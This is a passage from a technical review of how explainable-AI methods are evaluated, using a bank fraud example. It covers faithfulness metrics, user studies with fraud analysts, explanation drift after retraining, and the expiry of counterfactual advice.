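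Metrics can disagree without any of them being wrong. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement: different ideas of what faithfulness is, different claims that an explanation might make, and errors in measuring the same quantity. They attribute the differences among eight common metrics mainly to the different claims. Infidelity and Faithfulness Correlation test the sizes of the attributions, AOPC and PGI test whether the output depends on the important features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough.

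In DocXEval, the same explanation methods often scored well on the metrics for all three claims. Shanklin and colleagues proved that such metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders, but their proof concerns explanations of a single prediction. DocXEval averages over many predictions, so the two results are compatible. A bank that explains individual payments could still get opposite rankings.

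An evaluator can partly separate the sources of disagreement by repeating the test with many more random perturbations, because differences due to sampling should shrink. Those that remain may come from the metrics' definitions or from a systematic error, such as a bad replacement value. Changing only that value would help to tell which.

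## Studies with people and in real workplaces

Even if every faithfulness metric ranked the same explanation method first for the bank's fraud model, the bank would not know whether the explanations help its analysts catch more fraud. Finding out takes experiments with people, which researchers run much less often than they compute metrics. In most of these experiments, automatic scores have predicted human results poorly. The results also conflict, partly because the experiments measure different kinds of success.

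### Four kinds of success

| Measure | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Preference | Analysts choose the better of two explanations for a held payment |
| Predicting the model | Analysts guess whether the model will flag a payment |
| Joint decision | Analysts block or release payments with the model's help |
| A real task, such as finding a fault | Analysts discover that the model relies on the seconds in a timestamp |

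An explanation that does well on one measure may not do well on another. If the model flags every foreign payment above €300 and its explanations give this rule, analysts can predict every flag. But the rule does not help them tell which flagged payments are fraudulent. An explanation that exposed the timestamp fault would help someone looking for faults, even if most analysts disliked it.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that compared several ways of evaluating explanations. Neither how well participants predicted the model's output nor what they thought of the explanations indicated how much the explanations would help them with a real decision.

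### A survey of preferences

Stefanowski describes an online survey that 148 people completed for Zofia Frackowiak's master's thesis. For each photograph of a well-known animal, respondents saw up to six explanations of how a network had recognised the animal and chose up to two as the best. The explanations were shown without the methods' names. They came from RISE; ACE, which looks for recurring visual concepts; and ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a picture with learned examples.

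ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. But ACE scored highest for the bison and nearly tied for the elephant, and respondents with no experience of explanation methods preferred it overall.

The survey also asked which parts of each animal matter most for recognising it, and some answers correlated strongly with the choice of explanation. For example, people who considered stripes important for recognising a tiger or zebra tended to choose ProtoPNet. The points therefore measure plausibility, since the survey didn't compare the maps with the network's behaviour. If the network recognised zebras by the dry grass around them, people would probably prefer a false map that highlighted the stripes to a faithful one that highlighted the grass. ProtoPNet is also normally its own network, so its maps may not describe the same model as the maps from RISE.

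In a pilot, the methods' original maps looked so different from one another that they confused people, so Frackowiak redrew them all in one format. Stefanowski concludes that such studies need careful planning and at least a small pilot.

### Automatic scores against human results

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared automatic scores with the quality of decisions made jointly by people and a classifier. The study showed 320 lay people photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half saw photographs from ImageNet, and the rest saw dogs of 120 breeds. A third of the photographs were adversarial, meaning that tiny alterations had caused the classifier to mislabel them.

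Each participant worked with only one kind of help. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small areas of a picture that most support the label. The map of the most prominent object came from software that did not use the classifier.

| Help besides label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
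| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Participants did about as well with the map that ignored the classifier as with Grad-CAM, so any information Grad-CAM gave about the classifier helped them little with this task.

These averages depend on the mix of photographs, since the classifier was wrong about two thirds of them. In a second analysis, Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial photographs and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in practice. The three similar photographs, which had hurt accuracy on dogs, now gave the best result, 82.9% against 81.1% for the classifier alone. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 84.8% without a map to as much as 88.8% with one.

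They then took the 150 ordinary photographs in each dataset that the classifier had labelled correctly, and correlated human accuracy with three automatic scores. These were the Pointing Game and two measures of how much the highlighted area overlaps a box that people had drawn around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 for the Pointing Game and 0.22 and 0.15 for the overlap scores. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

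This evidence against automatic metrics has two limitations. First, all three scores measure whether the map is in the expected place, so the result does not extend to faithfulness metrics such as deletion. Second, only about two people saw each photograph with each kind of map, so the accuracy for a single photograph was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. That much noise could hide a moderate correlation.

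*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested faithfulness metrics in a study where 1,150 participants had to predict an image classifier's output. The study covered three situations: finding a bias in the classifier, learning how it handles images that are too difficult for untrained people, and understanding its failures. Explanation methods helped much more in some situations than in others, and no faithfulness metric predicted which methods would be useful.

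A metric might fail such a test because it measures faithfulness badly, or because faithfulness matters less to people than researchers assume. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by controlling how correct the explanations were. Their 200 participants saw explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and predicted the decisions of a simulated AI. The data were artificial time series, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Some differences in correctness had no effect on how well people predicted the decisions, so even a perfect faithfulness metric would sometimes fail to predict understanding.

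Metrics for counterfactuals do no better. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found mostly small correlations between common automatic scores and people's ratings, and the correlations varied greatly between datasets. Combining several metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. The ratings reflect people's preferences, so the metrics may still measure what they are meant to measure, such as the size of a change.

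### Eight versions of Shapley values

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared metrics with several human measures. A Shapley value depends on what replaces a missing feature, and the researchers tested eight choices of replacement. Everything else on the screen stayed the same: the model's score, a bar chart of the four strongest features and a few short written reasons. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets on health, credit, income and card fraud. In each of 3,735 reviews, they judged whether the case was a risk and stated their confidence. When there was an explanation, they also said whether it was clear.

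The last three columns of the table are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an odds ratio of 1.5 means the odds are 1.5 times as high as in the comparison group. The comparison is with no explanation for confidence and accuracy, and with the average explanation for clarity. Deletion and insertion here track the model's certainty instead of its score.

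| Replacement for missing features | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Each feature's average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Random values within a range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values taken together from a real case | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
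| Values taken separately from real cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from a counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from cases with a chosen output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The version with the best deletion score was the least clear to participants, and the one with the best insertion score was the second least clear. The clearest version had unremarkable scores on both. The rank correlation between insertion score and clarity is about −0.7, but with only eight versions this could be due to chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also analysed individual reviews, accounting for case difficulty and participant experience, and found that none of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence. They report that explanations concentrated on a few features,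 which many researchers assume are easier to follow, were associated with lower confidence.

No version clearly changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the version that uses zero, the 95% range for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, they could be right anywhere from 68% to 82% of the time with them, so the effect could be anything from a harmful loss to a useful gain.

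The effect on confidence is clearer. All eight odds ratios are above 1, and four are further above it than chance would readily explain. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Their evidence is indirect, because greater confidence does not show that people followed the model more often when it was wrong.

To deliver explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version. The network for the counterfactual version matched the exact version's top feature only 53% of the time, and the network for the version based on similar cases only 63%. The rise in confidence is more worrying because it was largest for these two versions, whose explanations often named the wrong main feature.

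### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Two experiments with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer show how much a study's design can affect its results. The first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), gave the analysts payments that the retailer's model could not classify with confidence. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

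Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, using payments they had not seen before, but changed much of the design. Jesus and colleagues had selected payments so that half were fraudulent, whereas the new study kept the actual rate of 15%. Amarasinghe and colleagues also used 500 payments per condition instead of 200 or 300, and let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they could in their normal work. They added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

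| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
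| With random features | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first study, the score lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points and explanations seemed to win most of it back. In the second, the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points and explanations added nothing. (Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.)

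The share of fraud in the sample explains part of the contrast. With explanations, analysts in the first study blocked fewer honest customers than with the data alone, but they also caught less fraud. Decisions about honest customers affect accuracy more when only 15% of payments are fraudulent. At that rate, the first study's error rates would give an accuracy of about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with explanations. Explanations would then raise accuracy compared with the data alone, although they lowered it in the first study. The score would still lower accuracy, so its benefit in the second study must have another cause. Analysts may have judged a realistic mix of payments better, or the first result may have been partly chance.

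Accuracy is also a poor measure of success when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which beats every condition in the second study. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue. Let B be the value of the honest payments that analysts blocked, F the value of the frauds they approved, and L the value of all honest payments. With the researchers' estimates for this retailer,

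revenue lost = (0.8·B + 3·F) / (4·L)

The 4 is the sum of an honest sale's value (1) and the customer's expected future purchases, which are valued at three times the sale (3). Blocking an honest payment costs 0.8 of its value, because half of these customers give up on the purchase and a tenth never come back (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value.

Suppose 15 of 100 payments, each worth €100, are fraudulent. One analyst blocks 10 legitimate payments and approves 9 fraudulent ones, for an accuracy of 81% and a loss of 10.3%. Another blocks 20 legitimate payments and approves 5 fraudulent ones, for a lower accuracy of 75% but also a lower loss of 9.1%. In the study, neither the score nor any explanation made a significant difference to the loss.

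The conditions a study compares affect what it can show about explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to an experiment in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than without either. Nobody saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions. In the fraud study, placebo explanations did about as well as real ones, so the content of an explanation seems to have had little effect on the decisions.

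Yet the analysts felt more confident with the real explanations. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They were less confident with the placebos and rated their information as poorer, so they could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one. But this could also lead them to distrust a faithful explanation. One of the irrelevant features in the placebos was the seconds in the payment's timestamp, and if a bank's model had learned to use the seconds, its faithful explanation would look just like that placebo.

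The study leaves open whether explanations do harm. Analysts caught between 30% and 41% of the fraud in the five conditions with explanations, compared with 49% with the score alone. But each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to distinguish a ten-point drop from chance. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with explanations last and the placebos after the real ones, so practice may have influenced the results. The redesign changed so much at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

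In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that made no sense and working faster as a result, while another reported double-checking such explanations. The analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data, and for information on how accurate past explanations had been.

### Testing the parts and the whole

If faithful explanations can fail to help users and false ones can reassure them, a single test cannot show whether an explanation system is good. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) propose testing the system's parts separately. One part computes the explanation, another presents it as a chart or a sentence, and a third handles communication between the system and the user. They argue that computation mainly needs algorithmic tests, while presentation and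 communication need tests with users. Researchers should then test the complete system in the setting where people will use it.

This division helps show where an explanation fails. Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that people looking at a decision tree wrongly pick the feature at the top as the most important. The tree is the model itself, so the explanation is already perfectly faithful, and making it more faithful could not fix the problem. A user study of the whole system would show only that people had misunderstood something. Sokol and Vogt add that a poor model can also distort the results, because users may blame the explanation for the model's mistakes.

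Separate tests would also save work, since researchers could reuse parts that had already passed. For example, Sokol and Vogt suggest that a new counterfactual method needs only algorithmic tests, because earlier studies have tested this type of explanation with people. This shortcut is risky because counterfactual metrics match people's ratings only weakly. People may like counterfactuals in general and still dislike the ones that score best on these metrics. The comparison of Shapley versions supports this concern, because clarity varied even though the presentation was identical. Testing the parts can show where a system fails, but the whole system still needs to be tested.

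Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where 20 researchers drafted three study designs for others to reuse, each with a different purpose. They too want technical checks of an explanation before any user study.

The first aims to improve a model that sorts images of tumours into five types but confuses two of them. Medical experts, working with or without explanations, check the model's labels for 20 images, three of which are wrong, and correct them where needed. The researchers retrain the model on the corrections and measure whether it improves. This tests a real task directly, but with only three errors per expert the results would be very coarse, and 20 labels may be too few to change the model noticeably.

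The second is about whether applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs can judge the fairness of a system that screens job applications. An online study would compare six versions of the interface. It would measure perceived fairness, trust and satisfaction, as well as whether people actually understood the explanations, with separate checks of fidelity and stability. Stumpf and colleagues expect to have difficulty recruiting enough hiring managers, and ordinary volunteers cannot easily stand in for them.

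In the third design, a nurse decides which of ten patients gets the only free bed in intensive care. The nurse chooses alone, then sees the model's ranking, with or without an explanation, and makes a final choice. The model is right 80% of the time. The measures are how often nurses follow correct advice, reject correct advice and follow wrong advice.

Counting these separately matters because overall accuracy can rise even as nurses catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose nurses choose correctly in 75 of 100 cases: 68 of the 80 where the model is right and 7 of the 20 where it is wrong. If a persuasive explanation made them follow the model every time, they would choose correctly in 80 cases but catch none of its mistakes. Separate counts would provide the direct evidence of automation bias that the Shapley study lacks. However, the design has no placebo explanation, so it could not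 show whether the content of an explanation made the difference.

### Sample sizes, single workplaces and persuasion

Experiments in real workplaces are usually too small to detect modest effects. A study needs about 820 payments per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 82% to 87% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in the share of fraud caught from 49% to 59% requires about 390 frauds per condition, or 2,600 payments at a fraud rate of 15%. The seven-condition experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues already required 3,500 professional reviews.

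Both fraud studies used the same three analysts, the only ones available at that workplace. Their different habits suggest that another three might have produced different averages, and reviewing more payments would not solve that problem. The experiments covered one retailer and about eight weeks of payments from autumn 2019, almost all of them payments that the model was unsure about. Unlike in their normal work, the analysts received no feedback on their decisions, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation deserved attention. Fraud also changes, so the results might not hold years later, even at the same retailer.

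The three fraud-related studies are not fully independent either. All of them involved researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and several researchers worked on more than one. None of the three found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the model's score alone, and the two that measured confidence found that explanations raised it. These results are still credible, since a company in this business has little reason to want explanations to fail, but they need to be replicated elsewhere.

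Explanations can persuade users without being faithful to the model, and larger studies would not solve this problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations led users to trust biased models. Random features would be a poor test for this effect in fraud analysts, who would spot them too easily. A bank could instead use a control that is harder to spot, such as the real explanation of a different payment with similar values. If analysts trusted it as much as the correct explanation, their approval would not be evidence of faithfulness.

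## Explanations followed over time as data and models change

The studies so far judged each explanation at about the time it was made, but a bank's explanations matter for much longer. A regulator may ask why the bank held a payment last year, or a refused borrower may come back after six months of saving. By then customers have changed their habits and the bank has probably updated its model. Few researchers have measured what happens to explanations over such periods, and Stefanowski observes that existing measures assess them at single points in time.

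### What drift and retraining change

Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as more foreign payments in summer. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If thieves learn to wait three hours between purchases, a short gap stops being a sign of fraud. *Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021) calls these two changes virtual and real concept drift, while other papers use "concept drift" for both. Either kind can be sudden or gradual. In gradual drift, old and new patterns alternate until the old one disappears.

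Drift changes the data a model receives without changing the model. Retraining fits the model again on newer data, and fine-tuning continues training the existing model.

| Change | Explanation made earlier | Explanation made now | Faithfulness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Still describes the model | Can change if its reference data change | Old replacement values may have become unusual |
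| Concept drift | Still describes the model, whose reasons may now be wrong | Faithfully reports the same outdated reasons | Can stay high while the model gets worse |
| Retraining | Describes a model no longer in use | Describes the new model | Scores for two models may not be comparable |
| Fine-tuning | May be partly out of date | Describes the adjusted model | A test that uses an adapted copy of the model needs a new copy |

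Data drift can alter an explanation even when the model and the input stay the same. Suppose a fraud model adds 0.001 to its score for every euro of a payment, and the average payment is €80. SHAP measures the amount against that average, so a €480 payment gets an attribution of +0.40. If the average rises to €130 and the bank updates its reference data, the same payment gets +0.35. Both numbers are correct, but an auditor comparing them might think the model had changed.

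### A fraud detector in four time windows

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) is the most direct test of drift on fraud data. It uses a public set of about 590,000 card payments, sorted by time. The first 60% served as training data, and the rest formed four windows of 59,054 payments each.

The detector was an isolation forest, which learns without fraud labels. It splits the data at random again and again, and gives a high anomaly score to payments that end up alone after few splits. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a payment through these splits and credits the feature used at each one with

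weight = training payments before the split / training payments left on this payment's side

A split that leaves 10 of 1,000 payments gives its feature a weight of 100, while one that leaves 900 gives a weight of 1.1. ExIFFI adds up each feature's weights over all the trees.

Ozechi measured fidelity with a removal test. The test replaces the five highest-ranked features with their medians from the training period, giving an altered payment x′, and computes

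relative change = |score(x′) − score(x)| / |score(x)|

A larger change counts as better. As a control, Ozechi did the same with randomly chosen features. ExIFFI's top feature had about 24 times the effect of a random one, and its top 20 had about 12 times the effect of 20 random ones, so the explanations clearly contained information about the detector.

In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution than in the training period. Two tests found no significant concept drift. In one, a separate fraud classifier trained on the first period did not get significantly worse later. In the other, knowing which payments were fraudulent did not help another classifier tell old payments from new ones.

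Ozechi then computed the fidelity score for the original detector and for four detectors that were each trained on a single window.

| Detector trained on | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original period | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 |
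| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 |

For the original detector, replacing the top five features changed the anomaly score by 3.5% in the first window and 3.2% in the last, a relative fall of 9%.

A second comparison tested whether the original detector's explanations still fit an updated one. For each window, Ozechi trained a new detector on all the data up to that point. The features that the original detector's explanations ranked highest had 72% to 77% as much effect on the new detector as its own top features, and this gap did not widen from the first window to the last. They also had 14 to 16 times the effect of random features. Ozechi concludes that explanations are specific to the model that produced them, and that anyone who needs an accurate account of current decisions should regenerate them after every update. A question about last year's payment still calls for the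 old explanation, which describes the model that held the payment, so the bank should store each explanation with the version of the model that produced it.

### Did the explanations get worse?

The 9% fall is weak evidence that explanations decay. If explanations became less faithful as a detector aged, those for the detector trained on window 4 should score highest on window 4. Instead, they scored highest on window 1 and lowest on window 4. The original detector, the oldest of the five, also had the highest score in every window. Something about the later payments seems to lower the score for all these detectors.

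The replacement values may be part of the cause. They were always medians from the training period, so how much a replacement changes a payment depends on how far that payment lies from the old medians. If the unusual payments in window 4 have amounts closer to the old median than those in window 1, replacing the amount will change the anomaly score less, even if the explanations are equally good. Repeating the test with medians from each window would show how much this matters.

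Feature importance in the original detector also became slightly less concentrated, with the top five features' share falling from 18% in the first window to 17% in the last. When importance is spread over more features, removing five of them should change the anomaly score less, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would score lower on the metric. The metric measures only how far the anomaly score moves and doesn't compare this with the change the explanation implies.

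The stable gap between old and fresh explanations could also come from retraining alone. An isolation forest chooses its splits at random, so even two detectors trained on the same payments would differ, and each one's explanations would probably fit that detector best. That would explain why the gap appears at the first update and never grows. The missing control is a second detector trained on the original period with different random splits. If its explanations also had about 75% of the effect, drift would have contributed nothing to the gap.

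The drift was widespread but mostly small. With more than 400,000 payments in each comparison, a difference of about 0.6 percentage points between two cumulative distributions is enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. The average divergence between old and new distributions was below 0.002, where 0 means they are identical and complete separation would give at least 0.69. The finding of no concept drift is rather uncertain. Fewer than 5% of the payments were fraudulent, so even a considerable change in what fraud looks like would hardly affect a classifier that has to work out when each payment was made, fraudulent or not.

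Detection got worse at the same time, with the original detector's F1 score falling from 0.27 to 0.20. The study therefore does not show explanations failing while performance holds, which is the case that would most worry a bank. Ozechi acknowledges this in the discussion but concludes that detection metrics do not reveal a loss of fidelity. The study also covers only one dataset, one type of detector, one explanation method and one metric. Its firmest result is that an earlier model's explanations keep much of their relevance after an update but fit the new model less well than the new model's own explanations do.

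### Counterfactuals that expire

Like an outdated attribution, an outdated counterfactual misinforms the reader, but it can also cost a customer money. Suppose a lender approves a loan if income plus savings is at least 10 (in some convenient unit). It refuses an applicant with an income of 6 and savings of 2, and correctly tells her that an income of 8 would have been enough. A year later she applies again with an income of 8, which brings her total to 10, but the lender has retrained its model and the threshold is now 11. The lender refuses her again, even though she did exactly what the explanation suggested.

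The usual metric, validity, measures whether the change flips the decision on the day the lender creates the explanation. This counterfactual would have received a perfect score, but the applicant needs the change to still flip the decision when she returns.

A safety margin protects the advice only against small changes in the threshold. If the lender had asked for an income of 9, the advice would still have worked at a threshold of 11 but not at 12, and if the threshold had stayed at 10, she would have had to earn more than necessary. Retraining can also change which feature matters most. If the new rule is 0.5 × income + 1.5 × savings ≥ 10, an income of 8 with savings of 2 gives only 7, so she is still 3 short after raising her income as advised. She would need an income of 14, or could have kept her income of 6 and raised her savings to about 4.7.

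Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained a classifier on 1,000 artificial cases, generated counterfactuals, then updated the classifier on 2,000 further cases while the correct rule slowly changed. They used three standard artificial data streams and two classifiers, a logistic regression and a decision tree that adapts to new data. In the stream called Rotating Hyperplane, the boundary between the classes rotates, much as in the second version of the loan example. The main counterfactuals came from RobX, a method designed to give advice that stays valid when the model changes.

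They also tested a way to repair old counterfactuals. Every ten cases, the program checks whether each one still works and whether the model gives the desired outcome a probability of at least 0.6. If not, it moves the counterfactual x′ a small step:

x′ ← x′ + 0.05·d, where d points along 2û + r̂

Here û is a unit vector in a direction that should restore the desired outcome, and r̂ is a unit vector pointing back towards the original applicant. One version of the repair finds û by fitting a local linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does. The other points û towards recent cases that had the desired outcome and that the classifier predicted correctly.

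In the loan example, the first version changes the advice, so the lender would now ask for more savings as well as a higher income. The old counterfactual is an income of 8 and savings of 2, and the threshold is 11. Raising either feature helps equally, but the pull back towards her original income of 6 works against raising income further. With steps of 0.5, the counterfactual moves to 8.1 and 2.5, then to 8.3 and 3.0, where the total passes 11.

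The table shows the results after all 2,000 cases for the version that moves towards recent cases. Distance is the size of the change the applicant must make, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the distance for new counterfactuals from Growing Spheres, a method that searches outwards from the applicant until it finds a case with the desired outcome.

| Stream and classifier | Still valid, unrepaired | Valid, repaired | Distance, unrepaired | Distance, repaired | Distance, new search |
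|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane, logistic regression | 29% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Hyperplane, tree | 35% | 100% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Sine, logistic regression | 75% | 100% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Sine, tree | 71% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| SEA, logistic regression | 100% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| SEA, tree | 99% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

On the rotating stream, about two thirds or more of the supposedly robust counterfactuals became invalid. On SEA, almost all of them stayed valid, although counterfactuals from Growing Spheres, which have no safety margin, did lose validity. How long a counterfactual stays valid therefore depends on how the world changes, which a lender cannot know when it gives the advice.

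### What repair costs

Repair restored nearly all the counterfactuals, but the repaired versions usually required a slightly larger change than the originals. They required a much larger change than counterfactuals from a new search, about twice as large on the rotating stream. Kostrzewa and colleagues attribute this difference to plausibility, because repaired counterfactuals lie among real cases that had the desired outcome, while those from a new search often lie just across the decision boundary. With logistic regression on the rotating stream, 92% of the recent cases nearest to a repaired counterfactual had the desired outcome, compared with 49% for Growing Spheres.

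Whether repair saves computing time depends on the method it is compared with. On the rotating stream with the tree, 200 rounds of repair took 2.4 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for running RobX once. But the simplest method, which returns the nearest known case with the desired outcome, took 0.047 seconds for eight rounds. At that rate, 200 rounds would take about 1.2 seconds, half as long as the repairs. All its counterfactuals were valid and required smaller changes, though they were less plausible.

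These experiments used simple artificial data with slow drift, as Kostrzewa and colleagues stress. They also had no drift-free stream for comparison. A classifier that has seen only 1,000 cases would keep changing as it learned from 2,000 more, even if the correct rule stayed fixed, so some of the lost validity may be due to ordinary learning rather than drift.

Repair also updates the counterfactual only on the lender's computer, which does not help an applicant who was given the first version. An applicant cannot follow advice that may change every ten cases. The method also measures distance from her original position, ignoring any progress she has made. A lender could avoid the problem by promising to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period, or by looking for advice that holds under several versions of its model. In the first loan example, an income of 9 satisfies both the old threshold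 and the new one. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a query tool that can search for counterfactuals across several models. Its reasoning is exact for decision trees, but for other models it relies on a tree that imitates them, and it cannot query a model that does not exist yet.

### A score for stability across model versions

Some researchers treat any change in an explanation after an update as a fault. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a family of scores called the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). Its model-evolution score compares the explanations that two versions of a model give for the same input:

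ERI-M = 1 / (1 + distance between the old and the new explanation)

The score is 1 if the explanation has not changed and approaches 0 as the distance grows. Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model, and the attributions for the €480 payment go from 0.41, 0.27, 0.24 and −0.03 to 0.30, 0.35, 0.25 and −0.01. The ordinary straight-line distance between these lists is 0.14, so ERI-M is 0.88. The number means little in isolation. If the bank expressed its fraud scores from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the distance would be 14 and ERI-M would be 0.07. (A distance that compares only directions would avoid this.)

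Sengupta and colleagues intend the score for small updates that leave performance unchanged, but such an update can still change how the model uses its inputs. For example, when the lender's rule changes from income + savings to 0.5 × income + 1.5 × savings, an applicant with 4 of each gets a total of 8 from both versions. With a baseline of zero, a faithful explanation attributes 4 to income and 4 to savings in the first version, and 2 and 6 in the second. The distance between these attributions is 2.8 and ERI-M is only 0.26, although both explanations are exactly right. A faithful explanation should change when the model uses its inputs differently, but this score penalises that change.

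ERI also rewards explanations that ignore the model. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a method that always returns the same numbers gets the highest possible ERI but is useless. Their results suggest that less extreme methods can have the same problem. The table shows the measured distances between model versions for three datasets, where a lower distance counts as more reliable.

| Explanation method | Brain signals | Human movement | Electricity demand |
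|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.682 | 0.323 | 0.931 |
| SHAP | 0.841 | −0.289 | 0.559 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.968 | 0.782 | 0.925 |
| Random numbers | 0.602 | 0.431 | 0.444 |

Random explanations, the control, score as more reliable than all three real methods on two of the three datasets, so a bank should not use this metric to choose a method. One of the distances is also negative, which the paper's definition does not allow. It would give an ERI-M of 1.41 on a scale that ends at 1, so the table probably contains an error or reports a different quantity.

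Sengupta and colleagues suggest using ERI to choose between equally accurate versions of a model. In their test on simulated electricity data, the version with the best ERI also had the lowest prediction error. Choosing by ERI therefore did no harm in that case, but the test could not show a benefit, because choosing by prediction error would have picked the same version.

### Comparing changes in explanations with changes in behaviour

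The remedy is to measure how the model's behaviour changed and check whether the explanation changed to match. Both versions give the applicant with 4 and 4 the same total, so the evaluator has to compare how they respond to changes in the input as well as their outputs. This can be done by replacing one feature at a time, using the same replacement value for both versions, and recording how much each output changes. Replacing the applicant's income with zero lowers the old total by 4 and the new one by 2, so the effect of income has fallen by 2, while the effect of savings has risen from 4 to 6. The attributions also changed by −2 and +2, so they match the change in behaviour exactly. A method that always returned 4 and 4 would miss both changes by 2, even though its ERI-M is perfect.

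Each time a bank retrains its model, it could explain the same set of stored payments and compare changes in the explanations with changes in the measured effects. It would first need to know how much explanations vary without drift. It could explain the same model twice to measure variation from the method's random sampling, then retrain on the same data with a different random start to measure variation from training. If explanations change by more than this while the measured effects stay the same, the explanation method may be unreliable. If the effects change but the explanations do not, the explanations are probably insensitive to the model.

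The test measures effects by removing features, so it can miss a change when other features carry the same information. Outdated replacement values can also distort a change. Repeating the comparison with replacement values from the old period and then from the new one would reveal this distortion.

### Tracking prototypes and groups

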